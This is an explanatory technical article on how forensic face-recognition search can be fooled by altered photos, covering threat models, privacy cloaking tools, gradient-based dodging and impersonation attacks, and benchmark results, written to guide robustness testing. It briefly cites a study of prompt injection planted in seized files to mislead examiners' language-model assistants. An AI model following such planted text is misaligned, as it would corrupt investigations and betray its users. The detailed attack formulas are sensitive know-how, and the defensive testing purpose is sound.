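# Adversarial robustness of identity-sorting image classifiers in forensic software, and how to test it

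## How forensic software sorts images by identity

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers, phones and storage media, usually for a criminal investigation. Much of that data is photographs, and many forensic software suites now include face recognition, which compares faces numerically and estimates whether two of them belong to the same person. Identity sorting means searching or grouping images by the person they show. It spares an examiner from looking at every picture, but nobody may ever look at a photo that the software fails to connect with a suspect. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to produce correct output when someone has designed the input to make it err, for example by altering photos beforehand so that the software won't match them to a suspect.

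Suppose the police have seized a phone, and an examiner has one picture of a man and wants to find every photo on the phone in which he appears. A typical case can involve tens of thousands of photos, according to *AI-Powered Picture Analysis with BelkaGPT*, a guide from the maker of the forensic suite Belkasoft X. The examiner uploads the picture, and the software displays images from the phone that contain similar faces, with the most similar first. If the uploaded picture shows several people, each face gets its own set of results. A human still has to look at these candidates and decide which are true matches.

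### From files to a list of candidates

Vendors say little about what happens in between. Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, found no public information about the algorithms inside the two commercial products they tested. *Deep Learning-based Facial Detection and Recognition in Still Images for Digital Forensics* (Domingues and Rosário, 2019) describes FDRI, an older add-on for the free forensic suite Autopsy. FDRI is open source, so anyone can inspect its steps, but its accuracy doesn't indicate how accurate commercial products are in 2026.

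Autopsy reads a forensic copy of the device and recovers what deleted material it can, then FDRI copies out the JPEG and PNG images. Domingues and Rosário counted 238,345 files on the disk of one laptop in daily use, including 6,623 images. Some images were corrupt, empty or too small, which left 5,420 to analyse. FDRI first resizes the images, repeatedly halving those that exceed 2,500 pixels a side and doubling those that fall below 1,200.

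Next, a neural network looks for faces and draws a box around each one. It cannot find a face smaller than 80 by 80 pixels. FDRI flagged 251 of the 277 laptop images that contained a face. Fourteen of the 26 it missed had faces below the size limit. The other twelve were large, badly lit sports photos that FDRI had scaled down by half, which made the faces smaller. When the researchers cut those twelve into quarters instead of shrinking them, the detector found faces in three. It also marked a car's spinning wheel and the buttons on a piece of sound equipment as faces.

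A face that the detector misses never reaches the recognition stage. FDRI locates five landmark points on each detected face and uses them to align the face to a standard position. The cropping and resizing in this step also change any alterations someone has already made to the image. A second network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. Davis King, who develops the dlib software library that FDRI relies on, trained this network on about three million photos of 7,485 people so that images of the same person would have embeddings close together. Only the distance between two embeddings is useful; no single number represents a readable feature such as the width of a nose.

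FDRI computes embeddings for the faces in the examiner's reference photos as well, and measures the ordinary straight-line distance between each pair. For embeddings x and y, that is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₂₈ − y₁₂₈)²].

If the distance is below 0.6, FDRI reports the two faces as the same person, and Autopsy lists the photo for the examiner to check. The 0.6 comes from King's training of the network, but the program applies it to distances it has already computed, so a developer could lower or raise it without retraining the network. Domingues and Rosário's claim that changing it would require retraining seems too strong. The error rates would change, which is a reason to measure them again.

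Face detection takes much longer than recognition. On a public benchmark of 13,233 photos, with the fastest of three graphics cards, detection took about 4,558 seconds and recognition about 11. This is probably why commercial suites process faces in advance. In Belkasoft X, the examiner has to enable an option called "Detect faces" during analysis, and a later face search covers only the pictures processed this way. A person's photo can therefore be missing from the results because the examiner didn't enable the option, even if the model works correctly.

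### What the products offer

The most common function is a search for similar faces. X-Ways' *Excire Forensics* describes an add-on for X-Ways Forensics, built on technology from another German company. The examiner marks a face in a picture, and the software finds that person in the photos of a new case. MOBILedit's *Data*, a manual page for the phone-examination program MOBILedit Forensic, covers a similar module called Face Matcher, which only the two higher editions include. It crops the face out of a reference photo and reports matching photos and, optionally, matching video frames. In a press release, Detego Global claims that its Analyse AI+ product recognizes faces in images and video at more than ten faces per second on a standard computer.

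Automatic grouping is nominally a different function from search. The release notes for Belkasoft X 2.10 (Belkasoft, 2026) describe both a search from an uploaded photo and a review of "pictures grouped by face". In the second, the examiner picks a picture already in the case and gets other pictures with matching people, which is closer to a search than to dividing the whole collection into one album per person. Griffeye's Analyze DI seems to have gone further. In *Industry Roundup*, a survey of forensic image tools from around 2019, Miller describes it as letting investigators separate out all the unique individuals in their material.

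Belkasoft's wording can also mislead readers about how similar a face must be. On both of its pages, Belkasoft promises results with "up to 50% similarity", which sounds like a maximum. Forensic Focus' *Belkasoft Advances AI-Assisted DFIR With Major Update To Belkasoft X And BelkaGPT* describes the list as running down to 50%, which makes more sense because a search that left out its best matches would be useless. Belkasoft doesn't explain on either page how the software calculates the percentage, so there is no reason to read 50% as an even chance that two faces belong to the same person.

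Searching by a known person's name differs from the other functions. Sanna and colleagues report that Excire Photo AI, the technology inside the X-Ways module, finds well-known people when the user types their names. X-Ways mentions only marked faces, and in Excire's *Search for people*, which documents the company's separate photo software, the user also starts from a face in a photo. However, Excire's *X-prompt AI* describes a free-text search in which users write a sentence about what they want to find, such as the Sydney Opera House at night. Sanna and colleagues say they typed the names into a prompt feature, so they probably tested this search. If so, the function has little to do with comparing faces. A text search connects words with pictures, and it could find a film star only because the star's name and face appeared together in the training data. It would not help find a suspect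 who isn't well known, and X-Ways' description does not indicate that its forensic module includes text search.

Sanna and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, only two forensic tools used AI at the time: Magnet Axiom and X-Ways Forensics. This was wrong in 2024 and would have been wrong five years earlier. FDRI already existed for Autopsy, which the same paper lists as a disk analysis tool. Miller found face recognition in AccessData's FTK, Cellebrite's UFED Analytics, Griffeye Analyze DI and Oxygen Forensic Detective, and face identification in the Semantics 21 products. That survey only shows what those five companies offered around 2019. The vendors' own descriptions support a list of at least four current products: Belkasoft X, X-Ways Forensics with the Excire module, MOBILedit Forensic and Detego Analyse AI+.

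Part of the confusion may arise because "AI" covers several unrelated jobs. Many suites label pictures by content, such as nudity, weapons or drugs. Magnet Axiom does this, and so does Cellebrite's Physical Analyzer, according to a post by the training organisation SANS. A content label applies to a kind of thing, whereas identity sorting concerns one particular person. Even Magnet's "human faces" label only marks a picture as containing a face. OSForensics likewise advertises face detection but doesn't mention matching one face against another.

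X-Ways sells both functions in one module but has changed them separately. *Excire* (Fleischmann, 2022), posted in the company's forum, announced a revised way of marking faces in May 2022 and new labels for weapons, drugs and nudity in August. Later updates reduced false alarms for pills and guns, with no mention of faces. A test showing that a product mislabels drugs is therefore weak evidence about how well it matches people.

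Detecting forged images is also a separate task. Miller describes a Belkasoft plug-in that looked for JPEGs that had been cropped, recompressed or otherwise edited. Such a detector could in principle flag a photo that the face search misses, since the face search compares embeddings and does not check files for tampering.

### Matches, errors and the threshold

Researchers distinguish three face recognition tasks. In verification, the software decides whether two images show the same person. In identification, it compares one face (the probe) with a collection of faces (the gallery) and returns the likely matches. This is what the examiner with the seized phone is doing. In clustering, the software sorts a whole collection into groups without a probe, ideally with one person in each group.

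All three can go wrong in two ways. A false match links two different people, and a missed match fails to link two images of one person. Domingues and Rosário measured both on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the public benchmark mentioned above, using 3,000 pairs of photos that showed the same person and 3,000 that did not. FDRI missed 57 of the matching pairs and falsely matched 16 of the others, or 1.9% and about 0.5%. (The paper appears to swap the labels on two summary figures here. From its counts, 99.5% of the reported matches were correct, and FDRI found 98.1% of the true ones.)

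Those are verification results, and the same software did much worse at identifying a person in ordinary photos. In a test on 56 casual pictures, 33 of which included a particular man, FDRI searched for him with five different reference photos, one at a time, and found him in 19 to 22 of the 33 each time. His identity-document photo, which shows him facing the camera with a neutral expression, did worst, with 14 misses and five false matches. With all five reference photos at once, FDRI found 27 and made six false matches. The test was tiny, with one man and 56 pictures, but the share missed rose from 2% to at least a third with any single photo, which is reason to be cautious about applying benchmark accuracy to a seized phone.

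Even a low false match rate can produce many false matches in a large gallery. If the benchmark's rate of 16 in 3,000 held for a phone with 20,000 faces of other people, a single search would return about 107 of them.

The number of errors of each kind an examiner gets depends on the similarity threshold, the score above which the software treats two faces as the same person. (FDRI uses distance instead, so a match has to fall below the threshold.) The small example search below uses invented scores. The probe is a photo of a suspect, and a higher score means the faces are more alike.

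| Gallery face | Similarity to probe | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the suspect, facing the camera | 0.86 | Correct match | Correct match |
| B: the suspect's brother | 0.63 | Correctly left out | False match |
| C: the suspect in sunglasses | 0.57 | Missed match | Correct match |
| D: a stranger | 0.22 | Correctly left out | Correctly left out |

At a threshold of 0.70, the examiner gets one correct match but doesn't see the photo of the suspect in sunglasses. At 0.50, the examiner gets both photos of the suspect, but also one of his brother. No threshold would return both photos of the suspect without his brother's, because the brother's photo scores higher than the one with sunglasses.

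The lower setting is often sensible for a search that a human will review. Domingues and Rosário call false positives a minor nuisance because an expert has to check every reported match anyway, while nobody gets a chance to correct a missed match. I would not extend that reasoning to clustering. If the software builds groups by linking each face to any other face above the threshold, a single false match between the suspect and the brother can put both people's photos in the same group.

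### Altered images and ordinary hard ones

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a model err while a person still reads it correctly. In the search above, suppose the phone's owner had made small changes to photo A that lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.45. The photo would drop out of the results at both thresholds, but an examiner who opened the file would recognise the suspect immediately.

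Photo C is hard for a more ordinary reason. The man put on sunglasses because it was sunny. Some of the misses in the 56-picture test may have similar causes, since the collection included people in caps and bike helmets and three dark photos of the wanted man taken against the sun. When test images differ from the training images in ways nobody intended to fool the model, the difference is called a distribution shift. Domingues and Rosário seem to have found a clear case. They searched 50 news photos from Asia for the actor Jackie Chan, who was in none of them, and FDRI reported him in eight without any tampering. They attribute the false matches to the limited diversity of faces in dlib's training data. The test is rough because it used only two photos of one actor as probes.

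A researcher can estimate how often the software fails on backlit photos by collecting a fair sample of them. Adversarial images come from someone looking for failures, so their success rate depends on how hard that person looked and how much they knew about the model. That rate can also include images the software would have missed anyway. With the first of its five reference photos, FDRI missed 11 of the 33 pictures of the wanted man without any attack. If someone had altered all 33 and FDRI had missed 11, the alterations might have had no effect. To find out, a tester has to run the clean (unaltered) copy of each image through the same search.

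A black bar across the eyes is deliberate, but if it also stops a person from recognising the face, it is concealment rather than an adversarial change. Deepfakes, which are realistic images that AI generates or alters, often of real people, are harder to classify. Sanna and colleagues include them among adversarial images in their research questions about face recognition. Under the definition used here, a deepfake is adversarial only if its maker was trying to make a face model err, and most makers are trying to fool people. When Sanna and colleagues test Excire with deepfakes, and with photos of people before and after surgery, they are therefore mainly testing how it handles distribution shift.

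## Who might alter the images, and what they can know

A robustness test has to assume something about the attacker. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible attackers: the person under investigation, an accomplice, and a third party who wants to frame or clear someone. The paper covers text that misleads the language models some examiners use as assistants, rather than face search, but the timing is similar. The attacker prepares the files before the police seize the device, and the attack takes effect later, on a computer the attacker has never touched.

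For face search, a sensible default is to assume an attacker who altered photos without knowing which product, version or similarity threshold the examiner would use, or which picture of the suspect the examiner would search with. The attacker never sees the result, so they can't adjust the photos and try again. Much of the research assumes a stronger attacker. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* that studies of attacks on face recognition typically assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model.

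### What the attacker wants

The most obvious goal is dodging, or altering a face so that it no longer matches its own subject. Whether this works depends partly on which photo the examiner uses as the probe, the image to search with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, found that earlier tools move altered photos away from a person's clean photos but leave the altered ones close to each other. A search with a clean passport photo would miss them, but an examiner who marked the person's face in one altered photo from the phone could find the rest.

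Wang and colleagues designed their own tool, Protego, to prevent this. They tested it on photos of 20 celebrities, using a face model that the tool had no access to. For a person with K photos in the gallery, they measured what share of the top K results showed that person. The share was about 72% with no alterations and at most about 1% when they altered only the probes or only the gallery. When they altered both, it rose to 18%, so even with Protego, a search using one altered photo could still find some of the person's other altered photos.

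Impersonation means altering a face so that it matches a specific other person. It could add an innocent person to the list of leads, or file the suspect's photos under someone else's name. It should generally be harder than dodging, since the altered face has to match one particular person instead of just not matching its owner.

An attacker could also try to merge two people's groups, for example with a single altered photo that resembles both of them. *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (2022) attacked the face-grouping service of Face++, a commercial provider, without knowing the service's algorithm. The paper used a separate clustering model to make the altered images, then submitted them to the service. The attack aimed to disrupt the grouping in general, which is probably easier than merging two chosen people.

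The last goal is to flood the examiner with false matches. *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models* (Kuppa, Grzonkowski and Lekhac, 2018) describes attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that a system becomes unusable. In a list that puts the most similar faces first, as in Belkasoft X, the false matches would have to rank above the real ones to do much damage, because the examiner could ignore those at the bottom.

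### What the attacker can know

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may know only that an investigation might happen, may know what kind of tool the examiner uses, or may know the exact product and how it works. The gap between the first and last levels can be small, because a vendor ships the same product to all its customers, and an attacker who guesses the product correctly can study a copy.

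Breitinger and colleagues make this point about the instructions built into language-model products, but it seems to apply to face models too. Sanna and colleagues report that Excire Photo AI has a trial version and runs on the user's own computer, so an attacker could test altered photos privately. This is still black-box access, because the attacker sees results but not the model's internals. The results would apply to the lab's version only if it used the same model and a similar threshold, and the forensic module may differ from a consumer trial.

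White-box access is realistic for FDRI, the open-source add-on described earlier, because anyone can download its parts. With a closed product, the attacker would have to extract the model from the program. An attacker without a copy has to make the altered image on a surrogate, which is an open model, and hope the attack transfers to the real one. A good guess about the face model may not be enough. When Croft and colleagues kept the face model the same and changed only the software that finds and crops the face, the attack success rate fell by up to 78%.

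A forensic test should therefore treat an attacker who has only surrogate models as its main case, and one who also has a trial copy as a harder case. White-box results are useful mainly as an upper limit on the damage.

### What the alteration has to survive

The owner usually wants to keep using the photo. *FoggySight* (2020) describes a scheme meant to protect people from face lookup services while letting them keep benefiting from their pictures. A person hiding evidence might accept uglier photos than a person posting a portrait, so no single perturbation budget fits every attacker.

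Messaging apps and social networks often shrink and recompress photos, and sources disagree about whether alterations survive this. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that small alterations rarely do, because JPEG compression can remove them. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports that alterations made by its tool, FaceCloak, held up under JPEG compression, blur and added noise. Both could be right, since the result depends on the tool and the strength of the compression. A photo that stays in the phone's camera folder doesn't go through this recompression.

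Kuppa and colleagues add five conditions for an attacker in a security setting. They assumed the model runs on a remote server, and they tested an online service that labels offensive images. Some of the conditions change when an examiner runs the software offline on seized data.

| Condition for the attacker | Remote service | Offline forensic software |
|---|---|---|
| Cause no errors | An administrator may notice them | Matters if the software lists files it could not process |
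| Raise no alerts | An administrator may respond during the attack | Matters only if the software warns the examiner about tampering |
| Stay within a query limit | The provider caps the number of queries | No provider counts queries to a local trial copy; without a copy, the attacker has no queries at all |
| Survive model updates | The provider may retrain or replace the model | Matters a great deal, since the attacker cannot know the lab's version |
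| Fool several models | More than one model may produce the answer | Matters if the product combines models or the lab uses a second product |

### Why missed matches do more harm

Dodging is the more worrying goal when a human reviews the results, because an examiner can reject a false match but never sees a missed one.

Examiners who check a tool's results see only the files the software returned, so their review won't catch images it missed. Sanna and colleagues conclude that human experts must fully check these results, but they also value AI because it can pick out the relevant files without an analyst viewing all the evidence. This protects the defendant's unrelated private data and spares analysts some disturbing images. A lab would lose these benefits if its examiners looked at every photo. At two seconds a picture, 50,000 pictures would also take almost 28 hours, and Kuppa and colleagues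 wrote in 2018 that many police forces already faced large backlogs.

The reply holds in a small case where the examiner actually looks through the whole phone, because a missed match then matters little. In a larger case, the examiner may still find the photo through its date, its location or the chat in which someone sent it. Dodging makes a photo less likely to turn up but doesn't remove it from the evidence.

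False matches can also do serious harm. Breitinger and colleagues include automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work, in their threat model, but they assume it and don't measure it in examiners. If it affects face searches, an examiner might accept a lookalike because the software ranked him first. Flooding the results with false matches can also make an examiner miss real ones, if the examiner stops before reaching the real photos.

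### Whether later models undo old alterations

Once the police have copied a phone, its owner can no longer change the photos in that copy, but an examiner can search it again with newer software. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues make a similar argument about photos posted online in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They tested two free privacy tools, Fawkes and LowKey, which slightly alter photos to stop a company that collects them from recognising the same person in a later, unaltered picture.

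They call this data poisoning, which normally means corrupting a model's training data. In their main experiment, though, the face model was already trained. It computed embeddings for a collection of labelled photos, and each new photo received the name of the person with the nearest embedding. This is close to searching a seized phone with a clean probe when the suspect's photos in the gallery are altered.

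The researchers used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities, they altered all of that person's photos in the collection, then tried to identify the person from clean photos they had held back. With an older model called WebFace, the error rate was between 55% and 77%, depending on the tool, compared with 8% without alterations. The researchers then trained WebFace on clean and altered photos of other people, and the error rate fell back to the ordinary level. This only required running the tools, which were public.

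They also argue that a company can wait for better models. An updated version of Fawkes caused errors on every clean photo with the model it was built to fool, and it worked on several other established models, but it failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but did poorly against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. It still roughly doubled that model's error rate, from 8% on clean photos to 16%.

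The release dates weaken these results as evidence that alterations fail against newer models. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, was older than both MagFace and CLIP, but it also failed against the older models, except for WebFace, which it was built to fool. The face experiments show that alterations often fail against a different kind of model, whether or not that model is newer.

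A test on ordinary objects gives cleaner evidence. Researchers altered images to fool four models available in 2015, then tested later models on them. A model from December 2015 correctly labeled only 8% of the altered images, compared with 76% of the clean ones. A model from October 2020 correctly labeled 57% of the altered images, compared with 83% of the clean ones. The old attack was much less effective against the newer model but still reduced its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

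*Face-Off* (2020) provides some evidence on the other side. It retested photos altered in August 2018 on the face-matching services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ two years later, and the alterations still worked on all three, to varying degrees. However, the photos came from a single test that altered Matt Damon's face towards Leonardo DiCaprio's, and the companies may not have replaced their models in the meantime.

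Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind Fawkes, told UChicago CS, his department's news site, that he expected such tools to keep a significant role "in the long run". He made that prediction in an article announcing Fawkes, before the later experiments. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that Zhao co-wrote and that was published after the critique, discusses both technical and social challenges for these tools. Newer tools don't settle whether his prediction was right. In Protego's main test, four of the nine surrogate models used the same training method as the target, so its success is little evidence that it would work against models that work differently.

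For a seized phone, the argument seems right about who moves first, but the examiner benefits only if someone reruns the search with a newer model. An examiner who doesn't know that photos are missing has little reason to do that. The attacker also needs the alteration to work only until the investigation ends, whereas a person hiding from online face search needs it to work for decades.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that a single unaltered photo online can greatly weaken a person's protection, because one good match is enough to reveal a name. This applies less well to forensic sorting, where the examiner often knows the name already and wants every photo of that person. Finding one unaltered photo wouldn't reveal the altered ones.

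### Altered photos and intent

Many people alter photos for reasons unrelated to the police. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, according to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* recommends it to ordinary computer users. Scientific American describes artists using related tools, Glaze and Nightshade, to protect their work from AI companies. The phone's owner may not have made the alteration, since a friend could have used Fawkes before sending the picture.

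Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector for altered photos and warn that police might target people whose alterations it finds. In a test with equal numbers of clean and altered photos, it caught 99.8% of the altered ones, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. That implies false alarms on about 0.2% of clean photos, or roughly 40 on a phone with 20,000 clean face photos. A detector trained on photos altered with one tool doesn't always work on photos altered with another. One trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of Fawkes photos.

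Even a correct detection shows only that someone altered the photo, not why. Clean originals stored beside the altered copies would suggest a privacy motive, because a person hiding photos from a forensic face search would have little reason to keep versions that the search could find.

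## How small image changes move a face embedding

Face search compares embeddings, so an altered photo drops out of the results only if the change moves its embedding far enough from the probe's. Fawkes, LowKey and Protego, the privacy tools described above, all compute a change that moves the embedding a long way but that a viewer barely notices. Researchers have tested such changes on open face models and a few online services, so applying their results to a forensic product is an inference.

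### The attacker's objective

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, state the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1, and let r be a reference photo. The squared distance between their embeddings is

D(x, r) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖²

and the software reports a match when D is below a threshold. In dodging, r shows the same person as x, and the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes the distance as large as possible:

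maximise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In impersonation, r shows the chosen other person, and the attacker makes the distance as small as possible:

minimise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8 means that no red, green or blue value may move by more than 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a larger change in a few places if the rest of the image stays the same. Neither norm measures what a viewer notices, since a change of eight levels is easier to see on a smooth cheek than in hair.

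Many face models use cosine similarity instead of distance. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is D = 2 − 2 × similarity, so an attack that lowers the similarity by 0.30 raises D by 0.60.

The dodging formula assumes that the attacker has the reference photo. A phone's owner usually doesn't have it and has to use another photo of the same person instead.

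### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of D, written ∇D. This is a list with one number for each colour value in the image, and each number gives the rate at which D would change if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs of these numbers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r)).

The attacker raises each colour value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, using the whole budget in one step. For impersonation, the attacker reverses the direction of each change.

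The gradient at the original image is accurate only for very small changes. The basic iterative method therefore takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇D(xₜ, r))).

Here α is the size of one step, and "clip" keeps each value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same method, usually with a random starting point. The random start matters if the attacker uses the photo as its own reference. D then starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to move in.

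The momentum version keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇D(xₜ, r) / ‖∇D(xₜ, r)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

μ sets how much earlier steps count, and the division puts each new gradient on the same scale. Momentum is meant to help an alteration transfer from a surrogate to another model, because a direction that recurs over many steps is less likely to be specific to one point in one model. It doesn't help against the surrogate itself, and on all 15 ordinary models in RobFR, the momentum version needed slightly larger changes than the plain iterative one.

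### Why many tiny changes add up

Yang and colleagues crop each face to 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 values in total. As a simplification, suppose the similarity between a face and the probe is a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.000001 or −0.000001. Changing one value by 8 levels would then move the similarity by only 0.000008.

If the attacker chooses the direction of every change to match the sign of its weight, all the effects point the same way:

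37,632 × 8 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.30.

In the invented search from earlier, photo A's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.56. The photo would drop out of the results at a threshold of 0.70 but stay in them at one of 0.50.

If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√37,632 × 8 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0016.

The two alterations change every value by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the similarity about 194 times as far as a typical random one. Random noise of the same size is therefore a useful control in a test.

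The example also gives a rough idea of why transfer can work. An attacker with only a surrogate will get some of the signs wrong. If 60% of the signs are right for the target model and 40% are wrong, the shift is 20% of the white-box attack's 0.30, or 0.06, which is still nearly 40 times the random shift.

Real models differ from this picture in several ways. The weights aren't equal, and values around the eyes and nose usually matter more than those at the edge of the crop. A value close to 0 or 255 has little room to move in one direction. Similarity can't go below −1 or above 1, so the effect has to level off. Most importantly, the weights change as the image changes, which is why an attack that takes several steps can work better than FGSM, which takes one. In RobFR, the median change needed to dodge ResNet50 was 2.64 levels with the one-step method and 1.59 with the iterative one.

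### What RobFR measured

RobFR dates from 2020 and was revised in 2021, so its models are old by current standards. It is still useful because Yang and colleagues ran the same attacks on 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences, and the commercial services of Microsoft and Tencent. The main results use the 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the benchmark on which Domingues and Rosário tested FDRI. Yang and colleagues altered one photo in each of the 3,000 matching pairs to test dodging and one in each of the 3,000 non-matching pairs to test impersonation. They repeated the tests on frames from YouTube videos, on a set that includes faces in profile, and on 6,000 pairs from the large MegaFace collection, and reached similar overall conclusions.

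Each model used the threshold that gave it the best accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs. These thresholds ranged from 1.083 to 1.683 on a squared-distance scale of 0 to 4. For each pair, the researchers searched for the smallest change that produced the wrong answer. The table gives the median size of that change for six of the models, in colour levels out of 255, for an attacker with white-box access.

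| Model | Accuracy on clean pairs | Dodging, one step | Dodging, iterative | Impersonation, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.75 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.09 |

With the iterative method, the median change needed to dodge a model ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 levels across the 15 models, which is far too small for a viewer to see. Yang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy did not bring robustness. Their results do show a weak relation for dodging, since the least accurate model needed the smallest change and the three most accurate were among those that needed the largest, but a model that makes a sixth as many ordinary errors as another can be almost as easy to fool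 deliberately.

They also conclude that a model's architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers) matters more than its loss function (the formula that scores its errors during training). This holds for dodging, where the median change ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 among models with the same loss but different architectures, and from 1.41 to 1.78 among models with the same architecture but different losses. For impersonation, the loss made the larger difference, with the median change ranging from 0.92 to 1.41 across losses and from 0.77 to 1.09 across architectures.

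In Yang and colleagues' iterative white-box test, 14 of the 15 models needed a smaller change for impersonation than for dodging, although the team describes impersonation as harder. The thresholds probably explain part of this. ResNet50's threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.19, and the embeddings of two unrelated people tend to have a similarity near zero, so a stranger's embedding doesn't have to move much to count as a match. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and dodging easier. In the master's thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) also found that white-box impersonation succeeded more often than dodging, on a system similar to FaceNet.

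Dodging was easier than impersonation when the attacker had only surrogate models. Yang and colleagues made altered images using four open models, then sent them to the commercial services. Against Microsoft's service, the attack success rate reached 76.7% for dodging, measured on matching pairs, and 65.0% for impersonation, measured on pairs of different people. The service was wrong on only 1.2% of unaltered pairs, so ordinary errors explain very little of this. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but the researchers still did not consider it reliable.

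For these images they used their own variant of the momentum method, which covers small patches around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while computing the gradient, and moves the patches at every step. This spreads the alteration over more of the face. Different face models rely on different parts of the face, so an alteration that depends on one region may fail on another model. With changes limited to 8 levels, this variant transferred better between the open models than the standard methods did.

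Transfer also depended on the pair of models. Images made on one model worked well against others from the same architecture family or trained with a similar loss. Small models designed for phones were the easiest targets. Images made on FaceNet, which differs from most of the others in both architecture and loss, transferred worst. An unusual model that a forensic vendor built itself may therefore be harder to attack than one adapted from a popular open model, but no one outside the company can check which kind it uses.

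### What the attacker needs to know about the model

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks that vary in the kind of alteration, the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and whether the attacker makes a new alteration for each photo or reuses one. The alterations include faint noise over the whole image and strong patterns confined to glasses, stickers or a face mask. Most importantly for a closed product, *FACESEC* separates knowledge of the model's architecture from knowledge of its training data.

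They tested this on five systems that each chose among 100 known people. The dodging success rates below are for noise of up to 8 levels and cover all the test photos, including any that a system would have misidentified even without alteration.

| What the attacker knows | Success rate across the five systems |
|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor training data | 40–87% |
| Training data only | 51–92% |
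| Architecture only | 81–100% |
| Both | 94–100% |

The gap was much wider for stickers. On the FaceNet system, they succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew only the training data. The one exception for noise was a version of ArcFace on which knowing the training data helped more (90% against 81%). A vendor probably helps attackers more by using a published architecture than by revealing where its training photos came from.

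Forensic search compares the embeddings of people the model has never seen, rather than picking from a fixed list of people. Tong and colleagues tested both kinds of system and conclude that the search kind is more vulnerable. Their results support this for glasses, stickers and masks, but not for noise. Noise crafted without any knowledge of the model succeeded on 26% and 55% of photos against the search versions of VGGFace and FaceNet, compared with 40% and 83% against the fixed-list versions. Someone altering files on a phone would be more likely to add noise than to paste a patterned mask over every face, so the lower figures are probably more relevant, though they come from only 100 photos.

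Reusing an alteration across photos worked badly. When 20 photos had to share one noise pattern, white-box success fell from at least 94% to between 3% and 21%, depending on the system. An owner who wanted to hide thousands of photos with noise would therefore need to compute a separate pattern for almost every one.

### Changing the appearance of the face

Newer attacks often use a generative model to change how the face looks. The model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. A small change to the code can make a person look older, turn the head or soften the light. The attacker searches for a change to the code, or to the model itself, that moves the embedding. The attacker limits the size of this change, rather than how much each colour value in the image changes.

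*ADV-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, June 2026) uses this approach for impersonation. For each pair of people, the method briefly retrains a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The training rewards images whose embeddings move towards the target person and away from the original one. A mask confines the changes to the face, and a description of the target written by another AI model guides details such as hair. The method then blends the new face back into the original photo.

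The experiment paired 1,000 source photos from each of two collections of high-quality portraits, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, with five target people. Each of the four face models was tested on images made using only the other three. Each model's threshold was meant to allow 1% false matches. The average success rate over all pairs was 85.9%, compared with 41% to 70% for three older methods that add noise.

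FaceNet was again the outlier, at 63.4% on both collections, while the other three models ranged from 88.8% to 96.2%. As in RobFR, an attacker does much better when the surrogates resemble the target model. Adv-TGD was also slightly worse on FaceNet than DiffAIM, an earlier method.

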